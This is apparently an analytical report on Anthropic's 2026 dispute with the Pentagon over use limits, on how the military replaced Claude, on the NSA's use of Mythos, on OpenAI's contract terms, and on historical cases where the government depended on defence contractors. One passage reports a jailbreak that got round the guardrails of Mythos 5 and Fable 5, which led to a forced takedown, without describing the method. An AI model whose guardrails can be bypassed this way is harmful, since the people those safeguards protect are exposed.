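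The forecast still helps in judging how firmly Anthropic held its limits. If "multiple billions" means at least two, the threatened punishment was at least 20 times the Pentagon contract's maximum of about $100 million a year. Suppose Anthropic expected to lose $3 billion in 2026 revenue if the ban survived in court, and thought there was a one-in-three chance that it would. Refusing would have had an expected cost of about $1 billion, not counting the contract. A company that cared about the limits only as marketing would probably have given in. But Anthropic may have been more confident of winning in court, or may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the whole threat.

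It is unclear whether Anthropic also gained customers by refusing. Its annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026, but total revenue doesn't show why customers bought. Some may have admired Anthropic's stand, though many probably just wanted the model. The government cited the company's growth that spring to argue that the designation had caused no real stigma. Lin gave this argument little weight, because by then her order was protecting the company.

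### Whether the government changed course

The Pentagon did not accept the two limits. It kept its demand for any lawful use and defended the designation in both courts. It yielded only on how it punished Anthropic. Its lawyers conceded that no law allowed the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and then stopped defending it, but Hegseth never withdrew the order. When Lin asked in March whether the government would agree to an injunction against the ban, its lawyers refused.

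Other parts of the government went back to Anthropic within weeks. By mid-April senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei on Mythos, the company's most powerful model at the time. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May government lawyers defended the designation in the D.C. Circuit while the administration was working out how to adopt Mythos. Dependence on Anthropic seems to have made officials eager to work with the company again, but there is no sign that it made the Pentagon more willing to accept the limits.

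This fits the bargaining model if the Pentagon thought that conceding a supplier's right to set limits would be worse than replacing Claude. But the model leaves out the two sides' dislike of each other. They had already quarrelled over state AI laws and chip exports. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Amodei told employees in a memo on 27 February that the government disliked the company partly for not supporting Trump, and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their deal was "straight up lies". The memo leaked, though apparently too late to influence the designation.

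An administration on better terms with Anthropic might have accepted the two exceptions, or quietly changed suppliers without a ban. Anthropic might also have fared better if it had kept the dispute private. The case is mainly evidence of what happens to a supplier that criticises this administration in public if Lin is right about the motive. If the D.C. Circuit is right, it is evidence of what happens to a supplier that refuses a contract term, which is more relevant to whether a government's dependence on a lab protects the lab's limits.

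The case is also unrepresentative because it went to court. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for about two years before the dispute, and during that time the government gave the company security clearances and praised its work. Officials may never have wanted to do what the limits forbade. If they did want to but held back because they needed Claude, the limits were working, and neither side would have had much reason to disclose it.

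## How replaceable Claude proved, and what its rivals accepted

When the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits in February 2026, it had no replacement ready for Claude on its classified networks. The time it needed to replace Claude roughly measures how long a lab's leverage lasts. The terms that rival labs accepted show what happens to a limit after the supplier that insisted on it is gone.

### Removing Claude during a war

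The United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of the ban, as Duffy points out, and Claude was used in the campaign. It ran inside the Maven Smart System, which picked out and ranked targets in real time, according to Washington Post reporting that McNamee summarised for the news site Capital Brief. Ticong (2026) recounts in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* that CBS News had similar information. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of other software, much like a chatbot, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

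The military fought at least the first two months of this war under Anthropic's restrictions. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reports that in late April the Pentagon was still using Claude under older terms of service that both sides thought too restrictive. So the limits held for as long as the Pentagon kept using the model, even while its lawyers called the company a security risk. They evidently didn't stop the military from using Claude to help choose targets. That suggests the limits hindered commanders little, though nobody outside the department knows what else they would have asked Claude to do.

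Before the break, an official told Axios that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" if it dropped Anthropic. A new model had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system, and Kahn said that even Microsoft Office takes months to install at the Pentagon. Engineers then had the harder job of reconnecting, one by one, the tools that developers had built around Claude. Air Force Times reported that developers were frustrated because they would lose the agents they had made to sift large amounts of data. After the order to stop using Claude, some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still creating automated workflows with it, which added to the work of replacing it.

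The department also had to find out where Claude was being used. It ordered contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, since a supplier's software might use Claude without the military customer knowing. The search was still going on in July, when the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

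### How long the transition took

In early March, senior officials expected replacing Claude to take more than a month and were preparing to bring in OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Some units moved at once, with a Marine Corps colonel saying on 20 March that the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June, however, the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as substitutes across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

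On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Palantir's Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If "months" means at least two, Maven took less than four and a half months from the ban. The whole transition would take about seven months if the last tenth moved on schedule. The department had given its staff 180 days, which ran out at the beginning of September, so the transition overran slightly.

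Seven months is longer than the three-month minimum that Defense One's sources had predicted for regaining an equally powerful tool, and much shorter than the 12 to 18 months that Joe Saunders had estimated for recertifying a system. But the figure is rough, because Michael did not explain whether his 90 per cent referred to systems, users or queries, and the remaining 10 per cent may well have been the hardest.

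A replacement can also be in service without being as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both, but he had led the fight with Anthropic and had a strong motive to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home matched four hours on government systems. That comparison is weak evidence about the models, because the official blamed the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, which offered no way to build agents or use AI inside an email inbox.

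Claude had also become easier for rival models to beat. By late April the Pentagon was no longer receiving Anthropic's latest updates, so its version of Claude was ageing while competing models improved. Withholding new versions puts pressure on a customer that wants to stay, but if the customer is already leaving, it only makes the old model easier to give up.

In February, officials thought rival models were "just behind", so most of what the Pentagon stood to lose by leaving Claude was probably the one-time cost of switching. A use limit, however, costs the customer something every month. Suppose, in arbitrary units of money, that the limit costs the government 2 a month, the rival model is worth 1 a month less than Claude, and switching costs 15. Leaving then saves 1 a month and recovers the switching cost after 15 months, so an official planning for five years would leave, while one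 thinking only about the coming year would stay. If the rival catches up, leaving saves 2 a month and recovers the switching cost in less than eight months. Only a lasting lead worth more than 2 a month would give the government a reason to stay indefinitely.

Replacing a second lab should take the Pentagon less time than replacing Anthropic. Michael told reporters that, apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind, and that it now wanted several. Once engineers have connected ChatGPT and Grok to the same systems, either can serve as a *second source*, a qualified alternative that the buyer keeps ready. Neither OpenAI nor xAI is likely to be as hard to remove from Maven as Anthropic was in February.

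### Mythos and the NSA

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with no ready substitute. Because of the model's hacking abilities, Anthropic at first gave it to only about 40 organisations, 12 of which it named. According to a source in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one of the others was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department was using a new Anthropic model while telling a court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

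The agency reportedly used Mythos for offensive cyber operations as well as to look for holes in its own defences. The Financial Times reported the offensive use and said that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. This work would not break Anthropic's limits, because its usage policy for military customers already allowed such operations.

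Civilian agencies also wanted Mythos, mostly for defence. The Energy Department worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid, and the Treasury about attacks on banks. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* said a department like Energy had no reason to care about Anthropic's quarrel over weapons. In the bargaining model, the Energy Department loses nothing from a limit on autonomous weapons, so even a small replacement loss is enough to make it accept the limit. A second official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win friends in government, but conceded that the tactics were working.

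The NSA needed Mythos partly because of a hardware shortage. Intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, but Mythos could run on older chips, The Decoder reported in a summary of a New York Times article. That supposedly made Mythos the only quick solution. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement also didn't cover the NSA, so officials lacked the paperwork to use its models, according to the Times article as republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

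The contract that Anthropic and the NSA were finalising in May reportedly bars the model from processing Americans' data and omits the "any lawful use" term over which the Pentagon talks had failed. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The contract is the best evidence so far that dependence can protect a use limit. Hegseth had ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, yet an agency in his own department was preparing to sign without it, apparently because it had no other supplier.

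The evidence is limited because it comes from anonymous sources describing a contract that had not yet been signed. The clause may also constrain the NSA less than it would some other agencies, because the NSA mainly gathers intelligence on foreigners, though it incidentally collects Americans' communications. And the agency's dependence may end when the new chips arrive. Intelligence officials hoped the Anthropic contract would lead to one with OpenAI.

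### What came of the effort to readmit Anthropic

By late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain risk designation and adopt Mythos. One source told Axios it was a way to "save face and bring em back in". Officials tried out wording with companies, including wording that might reverse the budget office's directive against using Anthropic. It was unclear whether these steps would settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or only make it easier for other agencies to work with the company.

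Progress was slow. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 10 June agency technology chiefs still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview at about that time, but it too was waiting for the White House to set clear parameters, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

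Then the administration forced Anthropic's newest models offline. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way round the models' guardrails, in Mythos 5 and in Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. On Friday 12 June the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At about 5.30 p.m. a letter imposed sweeping export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable. Amodei realised that the letter in effect meant withdrawing the models and called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

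Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, judged the first fixes inadequate and asked for more. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, cybersecurity experts had written to tell the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

The controls also hurt the government. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The administration was therefore willing to go without a model it badly wanted, at least for three weeks and possibly with an older version to fall back on. Losing the supplier altogether would be far more harmful, so a government that could never credibly threaten to exclude a lab may still be able to suspend its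 newest model.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the White House was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials could therefore deny a lab customers for its new models, a much bigger loss than a Pentagon contract. The June talks were about guardrails against hackers, not Anthropic's two use limits, but officials could use the same power to put pressure on any limit.

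On 2 September Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic", and added that the company had done what the government asked. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that Michael posted the next day that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry. The appeals court upheld that designation later in the month. So the White House effort restored Anthropic's standing with much of the government but did not end its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The officials who most needed Mythos were different from those who had to concede the argument about military limits.

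### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic. It described three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. These sound at least as strict as Anthropic's two. The difference lies in how the agreement defines them and who decides what they mean. The table sets Anthropic's position beside the terms that OpenAI has disclosed, mostly as Tillipman describes them:

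| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Two fixed exceptions to military use | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous | Limits that refer to the department's own policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic | The government, at least at first |
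| Technical control after delivery | Almost none | OpenAI controls access and runs its own filters |

OpenAI's agreement sets limits by citing the laws and policies that already govern surveillance, intelligence oversight, autonomous weapons and the military's role in domestic policing, rather than by forbidding uses outright. The contract forbids what the law forbids, so the company can accept "any lawful use" and still say it has red lines. Its terms differ from Anthropic's where the law allows a use that Anthropic would refuse. Amodei's main example was analyzing data on Americans that the government can lawfully buy.

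OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If that holds, the department could not loosen the contract's limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting its weapons policy, but officials can still reinterpret a rule without changing its text. Tillipman notes that without the agreement's full text, outsiders can't tell how it would hold the department to today's rules or who would enforce this.

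On 2 March Altman posted amendments. One provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This is closer to a plain prohibition, but Tillipman finds two weaknesses in it. The sentence begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which may mean that the government's reading of those laws determines what the prohibition covers. The word "intentionally" narrows it further. An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and, without having set out to monitor Americans, get back a list with 200 of them on it, along with their habits and associates. Unless the agreement defines domestic surveillance to include such by-products, or requires special handling for them, the department could argue that nobody broke the prohibition.

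Amodei's emails to Michael had warned of almost exactly this problem, and a rule about intentions does little to prevent it.

Another amendment has more effect. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Compliance is easy to check by finding out whether the NSA has an account. The exclusion probably also helped Anthropic, because it removed one of the few possible substitutes for Mythos and so raised the NSA's replacement loss just before Anthropic negotiated with the agency. However, OpenAI designed the restriction to be temporary, and by May intelligence officials wanted the new agreement.

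### OpenAI's technical controls

OpenAI may have accepted weaker wording than Anthropic wanted, but it may be better able to enforce it. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls access and monitoring, and that staff with security clearances stay involved. It can run and update classifiers, which are programs that flag or block forbidden requests, and can check for itself whether the department has crossed a red line. Anthropic could do none of this with Claude Gov after delivery, so OpenAI would be much more likely than Anthropic to find out if an official used its model for mass surveillance.

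It is unclear what happens when a classifier blocks a lawful request. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical controls as well as contract terms, so the department could argue that a classifier must not block any lawful use. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

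These controls also cast doubt on Michael's complaint that Anthropic might switch off a model during an operation. If OpenAI really does control access to a model in the cloud, it could interrupt service far more easily than Anthropic could with a model it had already handed over. Yet Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of interruption. The Pentagon probably cared more about which supplier claimed the right to interfere than about which one was able to.

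### What a right to terminate is worth

If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can terminate the agreement, though the company has said it does not expect a breach. Duffy regards termination as the only way to force the government to comply.

The threat to terminate deters the government only to the extent that it needs the product. Suppose a forbidden use is worth 10 to the government, there is a 50% chance that OpenAI would notice it and leave, and the government would lose S if OpenAI left. If S is 35, the government risks an average loss of 17.5 and keeps to the terms, but if S is 7, it risks only 3.5 and breaks them. Better monitoring wouldn't deter the government when S is that low, because even if OpenAI were certain to notice and leave, the government would lose 7 to gain 10.

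In September the Pentagon was running ChatGPT and Grok side by side, so it could have replaced either much faster than it replaced Claude. Having several suppliers protects the military if one lab refuses or fails, but it also weakens the only penalty OpenAI can impose for a breach.

Intermediaries make termination even harder. If a model reaches the military through Palantir or a cloud company, the rights may be split among several contracts, and the developer's agreement with the government may not control how people use the model in the field.

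### Why OpenAI amended its agreement

The Pentagon did not depend on OpenAI when Altman won the amendments. OpenAI had signed only three days earlier, and officials had not yet built their classified work around its models. Public and employee pressure better explains the timing of the amendments. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott of OpenAI had helped push Claude to first place in Apple's App Store. Altman admitted that the deal was "rushed" and had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

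OpenAI had good reason to listen to its researchers and users, because the researchers could easily find work at another lab and the users could switch to Claude in minutes. A lab depends on both groups whether or not any government depends on the lab. Pressure from them can therefore protect a limit even when S is zero, which the bargaining model does not allow for.

Employees and customers got OpenAI to ask for better terms, but the Pentagon's weak position that weekend may help to explain why officials agreed to them. They had just ordered the removal of the only model on many of their classified systems, on the eve of a war, and losing its replacement the same week would have been embarrassing. They also gave up little by accepting the amendments, since the surveillance clause left much of the interpretation to the government.

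Some Google employees had signed the letter, but by late April Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" in classified settings. Like OpenAI, it said its deal respected the same two red lines Anthropic had set. Companies may be able to keep announcing such lines indefinitely while leaving the government to decide what the lines mean.

Less is known about xAI's terms. It reached its classified agreement in February, after Hegseth's memo, so it presumably accepted "any lawful use". Altman predicted that xAI would do whatever the government wanted, but he runs a competitor and was guessing. But with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all available, the Pentagon needs only one of the three companies to permit a use, even if the other two refuse.

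## Defence contractors the government could not drop

AI labs haven't supplied the military long enough to show how officials treat a supplier they need but no longer trust, but arms makers and war-zone contractors have. An agency that distrusts a contractor can *suspend* it, which temporarily bars it from new contracts. Under the current rules, a suspension requires adequate evidence and generally ends after 12 months unless legal proceedings begin (Holland & Knight, 2026). An agency can also *debar* a contractor, usually for up to three years. Either step normally bars the company from new contracts across the federal government, but an agency can make an exception if it gives compelling reasons in writing.

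### How often large contractors lose business

In *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied what agencies do when a whistleblower accuses a supplier of defrauding them. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos matched the firms accused in 296 of these lawsuits, filed between 2000 and 2012, to federal purchasing records. For a four-year window around each filing, they tracked the firm's contracts with the agency it had allegedly cheated. They could separate the effect of an accusation from general changes in government spending because the suits were filed at different times.

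The agencies kept spending as much with the accused firms as before, but they replaced about 14 per cent of their "cost-plus" contracts with fixed-price ones. A cost-plus contract repays whatever costs the supplier reports and adds a profit, so a dishonest supplier can gain by inflating its costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier bears any overrun. After an investigation ended in a settlement, the agency cut its contracts with the firm by about 15 per cent.

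It makes sense for agencies to wait, since the government eventually declines to prosecute most of these cases. The later cut is evidence that officials don't simply overlook fraud by their suppliers. But the figure averages all the cases that ended in a settlement, while the claim that dependence shields a supplier is about the few firms that are hard to replace.

*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) comes closer to testing that claim. It looked at how share prices moved after press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in military procurement. Firms outside the Pentagon's top 100 contractors lost market value and then government revenue, while firms in the top 100 lost almost none of either. The difference in lost market value remained after controlling for firm size, the type of fraud and whether the firm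 had offended before.

This could be because the government spared the suppliers it needed most, or because large contractors had better lobbyists. The Intercept (2015) found that Boeing had spent over $16 million on lobbying Congress in the first nine months of that year, more than all but one other company. Firms in the top 100 are those that sell the most to the Pentagon, and they tend to be both politically influential and hard to replace, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

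Recent figures on exclusions have the same problem. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, which coordinates the system across agencies, counted 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments and 1,009 debarments in fiscal 2023. Together, these are about half the 5,179 actions that the watchdog group POGO reported for fiscal 2014. (A firm can count three times if an agency suspends it, proposes to debar it and then debars it.) In *Suspension And Debarment*, Robbins and Nguyen (2025) instead counted excluded parties at selected agencies that award many contracts. They found 258 in fiscal 2025, down from 415 the year before and the fewest in the ten years of their study.

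Robbins and Nguyen, both former debarring officials, also found that agencies exclude small American firms far more often than large ones. But there are far more small firms, so a rate would be more informative. The best available rate comes from an old POGO count, cited in Stevenson and Wagoner's *FCPA Sanctions* (2011). Between 1990 and 2002, the government suspended or debarred only one of its 43 largest contractors, for five days, although many of them had repeatedly broken the law or engaged in misconduct.

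The recent decline probably has little to do with dependence. Robbins and Nguyen suggest staff cuts as a cause, and they note that agencies now often talk to a company before issuing a notice, so it can reform early and avoid exclusion. Large firms may benefit most from this, since they can afford compliance departments. If so, some of the apparent leniency towards large contractors is what officials intend. The committee says debarment is meant to protect the government from future risk rather than to punish past offences, so a company that has really reformed is supposed to keep its contracts.

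### Leniency that dependence doesn't explain

Stevenson and Wagoner argue that some contractors are "too big to debar". Their main example is BAE Systems, the British arms maker, which paid about $400 million in March 2010 to settle an American case over corrupt payments abroad. Within a year, federal agencies had awarded it more than $6 billion in contracts. A 10 per cent profit on those contracts would have more than covered the fine.

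Prosecutors charged BAE with making false statements rather than with bribery, partly because European law required governments to exclude companies convicted of corruption from public contracts, and several European governments were BAE customers. The Justice Department later acknowledged that it had considered the harm debarment could cause, both in this case and in those of two German companies, Siemens and Daimler.

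So fear of debarment influenced the charges, but it isn't clear that American military need caused that fear. Siemens and Daimler were not major suppliers to the Pentagon, and prosecutors also considered the harm to innocent shareholders and employees. The choice of charge also mattered less in the United States than Stevenson and Wagoner suggest. They write that it insulated BAE from debarment, but the American rules they quote also let an agency debar a contractor for false statements. The agencies could have debarred BAE and still bought from it.

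Governments rarely debar companies from public contracts, even companies they could replace. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* cites an OECD report that found only two debarments in 427 foreign bribery cases. Governments can't have depended on nearly all of those companies. A low debarment rate among defence contractors is therefore weak evidence that governments shield them, unless similar but replaceable firms are debarred much more often.

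Some measures of leniency also exaggerate it. Aftergood (2019) describes a Pentagon report which found that the department had signed over $334 billion in contracts between 2013 and 2017 with companies that had faced fraud cases. The total includes firms that had only been indicted or had settled, and a few giant contractors can account for most of such a sum. Individual cases better show what officials were afraid of losing.

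### Boeing's rockets

In 1998 Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed to launch the Air Force's satellites. The Air Force later found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition. On 24 July 2003 it suspended three Boeing units involved in space launches. It also gave Lockheed seven launches that Boeing had won and disqualified Boeing from three more, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003). Universe Today's *Air Force Suspends Business With Boeing* put Boeing's loss at $1 billion.

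The Air Force could do this because Lockheed's Atlas V rocket could carry most of the same satellites. But Lockheed had no launch pad on the West Coast, where the government prefers to launch satellites bound for low orbits. In September, two months into the suspension, the Air Force hired Boeing to launch a spy satellite from California. The official notice, *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, 2003), called this a "compelling need exception" because only Boeing could meet the mission's requirements. The Air Force had already waived the suspension once, in August, to extend a contract for Boeing's Delta II, the rocket that launched GPS satellites, according to *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (The Seattle Times, 2003).

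The government thus depended on Boeing for some launches but not others, and it took this into account when it punished the company. To reduce that dependence, the Air Force let Lockheed develop a West Coast pad and said it would help build it, at a cost of $220 million, although the pad would not be ready for the spy satellite's launch in 2005.

Officials had intended Boeing's suspension to last 60 to 90 days, according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. It lasted 20 months, the longest any major defence contractor had faced. When the Air Force lifted it in March 2005, the company had to accept an outside compliance officer, a retired general who would report to the Air Force on Boeing's reforms. According to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*, the company had also reimbursed $1.9 million for the review, and the Air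 Force could reinstate the suspension if new evidence emerged.

Peter Teets, the acting secretary of the Air Force, welcomed Boeing back because the country needed two launch systems. The Air Force could suspend Boeing because it had a second supplier, Lockheed, but excluding Boeing for good would have left the Air Force entirely dependent on Lockheed.

The suspension covered only part of the company, so Boeing's fighters and tankers were unaffected. Agencies have also suspended parts of other large contractors. In 2010 the government briefly suspended one unit of L-3, another defence company, over allegations that it had spied on a military computer network, according to POGO. Suspending one unit is much less disruptive for the government than excluding the whole company, but it would be harder with an AI lab whose products all run on the same model.

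### The 737 MAX prosecution

Boeing's later case over its 737 MAX airliner more closely resembles a lab misleading a regulator about its safety tests. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, over the plane's flight-control software. The department agreed to defer the prosecution if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance.

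Three years later, two days before that agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-air. The department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Fort Worth, rejected the plea deal that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in overseeing Boeing. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in exchange for Boeing paying or investing more than $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest, but concluded that he had no power to refuse it.

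The Pentagon relied on Boeing for fighters, tankers and much else, and in March 2025 it chose the company to build its next fighter, the F-47. A conviction would have given agencies grounds to debar Boeing. But dependence doesn't explain the timing of the dismissal well, because the military needed Boeing about as much in July 2024, when prosecutors had secured a guilty plea, as it did in May 2025, when they gave it up. The judge's rejection of the plea and the arrival of a new administration are more likely causes. Prosecutors cited the uncertainty of a trial. If dependence mattered, it may have made the guilty plea acceptable to Boeing in 2024, since the company could expect the Pentagon to keep buying from it.

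The FAA was much tougher. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash, and after the panel blew out it limited Boeing to 38 planes a month. Its job is aviation safety, and neither measure reduced the Air Force's supply of fighters. A regulator can be strict with an indispensable military supplier if it can penalise a product the military doesn't need. For a lab, that might mean restricting the public version of a model while the army keeps its own.

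### KBR's bills in Iraq

KBR, then part of the oil-services company Halliburton, fed and housed American troops in Iraq and supplied their fuel. By 2004 Army auditors had found more than $1 billion in charges that KBR could not properly justify. Charles Smith, the civilian official who managed the contract, told KBR that the Army would withhold part of its payments until the company produced better records. The rules allowed him to withhold 15 per cent.

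Smith told James Risen of The New York Times in 2008 that the Army then abruptly replaced him and paid the money. Army officials denied moving him because of the dispute but confirmed that they had reversed his decision. They said KBR had warned that without the money it would pay its subcontractors less and services to the troops would suffer.

This is the clearest example of dependence protecting a contractor from a penalty, because the officials gave dependence as their reason. The penalty was also mild. Withholding 15 per cent would have left KBR in place and should not have reduced the Army's services. KBR put those services at risk by saying that it would pass the loss on. Penalties that leave a supplier running therefore work only if the supplier can't respond by cutting its service. A lab could similarly tell the army that a fine would delay the next update to its model.

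Auditors question a cost when the paperwork doesn't support it, and paperwork in a war zone is often bad, so the disputed charges were not necessarily fraudulent. On a separate contract to repair Iraq's oil industry, auditors questioned $263 million of KBR's costs, and in 2006 the Army decided to pay all but about $10 million, citing wartime conditions. Critics also pointed to politics, since Vice President Dick Cheney had run Halliburton before taking office. The explanation the Army gave for Smith's case fits it better than bad paperwork or politics does, because Smith was only asking KBR to produce its records before he paid in full.

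The Army later kept KBR on but split the work among it, DynCorp and Fluor, so that the three would compete for each job. Stevenson and Wagoner note that in 2009 KBR and Halliburton paid $579 million to settle a bribery case involving Nigeria, then the second-largest American settlement over foreign bribery.

### Blackwater and the embassy

The State Department hired Blackwater, a private security company, to protect American diplomats in Baghdad. In August 2007 a department investigator, Jean Richter, went to Iraq to review the company's work. Risen reported in 2014 that Richter had found numerous violations, and that Blackwater's manager in Iraq had threatened to kill him. Embassy officials sided with the company and told the investigators to leave because the review was disrupting the embassy's relationship with its guards. On 16 September, a few weeks after Richter wrote a memo about the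 review, Blackwater guards shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square.

The State Department could have ended Blackwater's contract or started proceedings to debar the company. It stopped the company's convoys for a few days, then let them resume, and in April 2008 it renewed the contract for another year. Patrick Kennedy, the senior official responsible, said the department could not operate in Iraq without private security firms.

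Kennedy was talking about private guards in general, though, and two other companies, DynCorp and Triple Canopy, already guarded American diplomats in Iraq. Blackwater had the largest share of the work and its own helicopters. In January 2009 the Iraqi government refused to license it, and by May Triple Canopy had taken over guarding diplomats in Baghdad, although Blackwater's aircraft kept flying for the embassy for some months after that. Officials had treated Blackwater as irreplaceable for more than a year after the shootings, but once Iraq forced them to, they replaced most of its services in about four months. They may have been right that a switch in 2007, when Baghdad was far more violent, would have put diplomats in danger, but it's also possible that nobody had looked hard for an alternative.

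The dependence did the most damage before the shootings, when it led embassy officials to send away the people inspecting Blackwater. This would not have appeared in any record of penalties, because the inspection ended before it could lead to a penalty. Iraq's government, which didn't rely on Blackwater, finally forced it out.

Blackwater also kept winning work after officials had time to find other suppliers. In 2010 it paid $42 million to settle violations of export rules and so avoided debarment. That year the Central Intelligence Agency gave it a contract worth about $100 million. The agency's director, Leon Panetta, said that Blackwater had underbid its competitors by $26 million and had reformed. Since the agency had other bidders, price explains that contract better than dependence does.

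### SpaceX and the power to refuse

None of these contractors refused a use of its product on principle. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has refused one, though not necessarily on principle. It was at first a way for the government to depend less on Boeing and Lockheed, which had merged their launch businesses in 2006 and left the Air Force with only one company to launch its largest satellites. SpaceX ended that monopoly in 2015, and the government now depends heavily on it.

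SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, kept Ukraine's army connected after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to the waters around Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. (Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk at first said that Musk had ordered existing coverage switched off, but Isaacson later corrected this.) In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown of coverage around Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukrainian forces were advancing there. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

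Musk's worry about escalation was a moral reason, and perhaps a good one. But it came from his own estimate of how Russia would react, made without access to government intelligence. Ukraine's commanders had no published rule from which to predict his answer. Anthropic's two limits, by contrast, were in a policy that the Pentagon had read before it bought Claude.

SpaceX came closer to stating a use limit in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using it to control drones. In a separate dispute over money, SpaceX told the Pentagon in autumn 2022 that it could not keep paying for Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely. Musk withdrew the demand for funding within days of it becoming public, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had signed a contract for the service. The Pentagon had responded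 to Musk's leverage by paying for terms it could rely on, and Anthropic's supporters hoped it would do the same with Claude.

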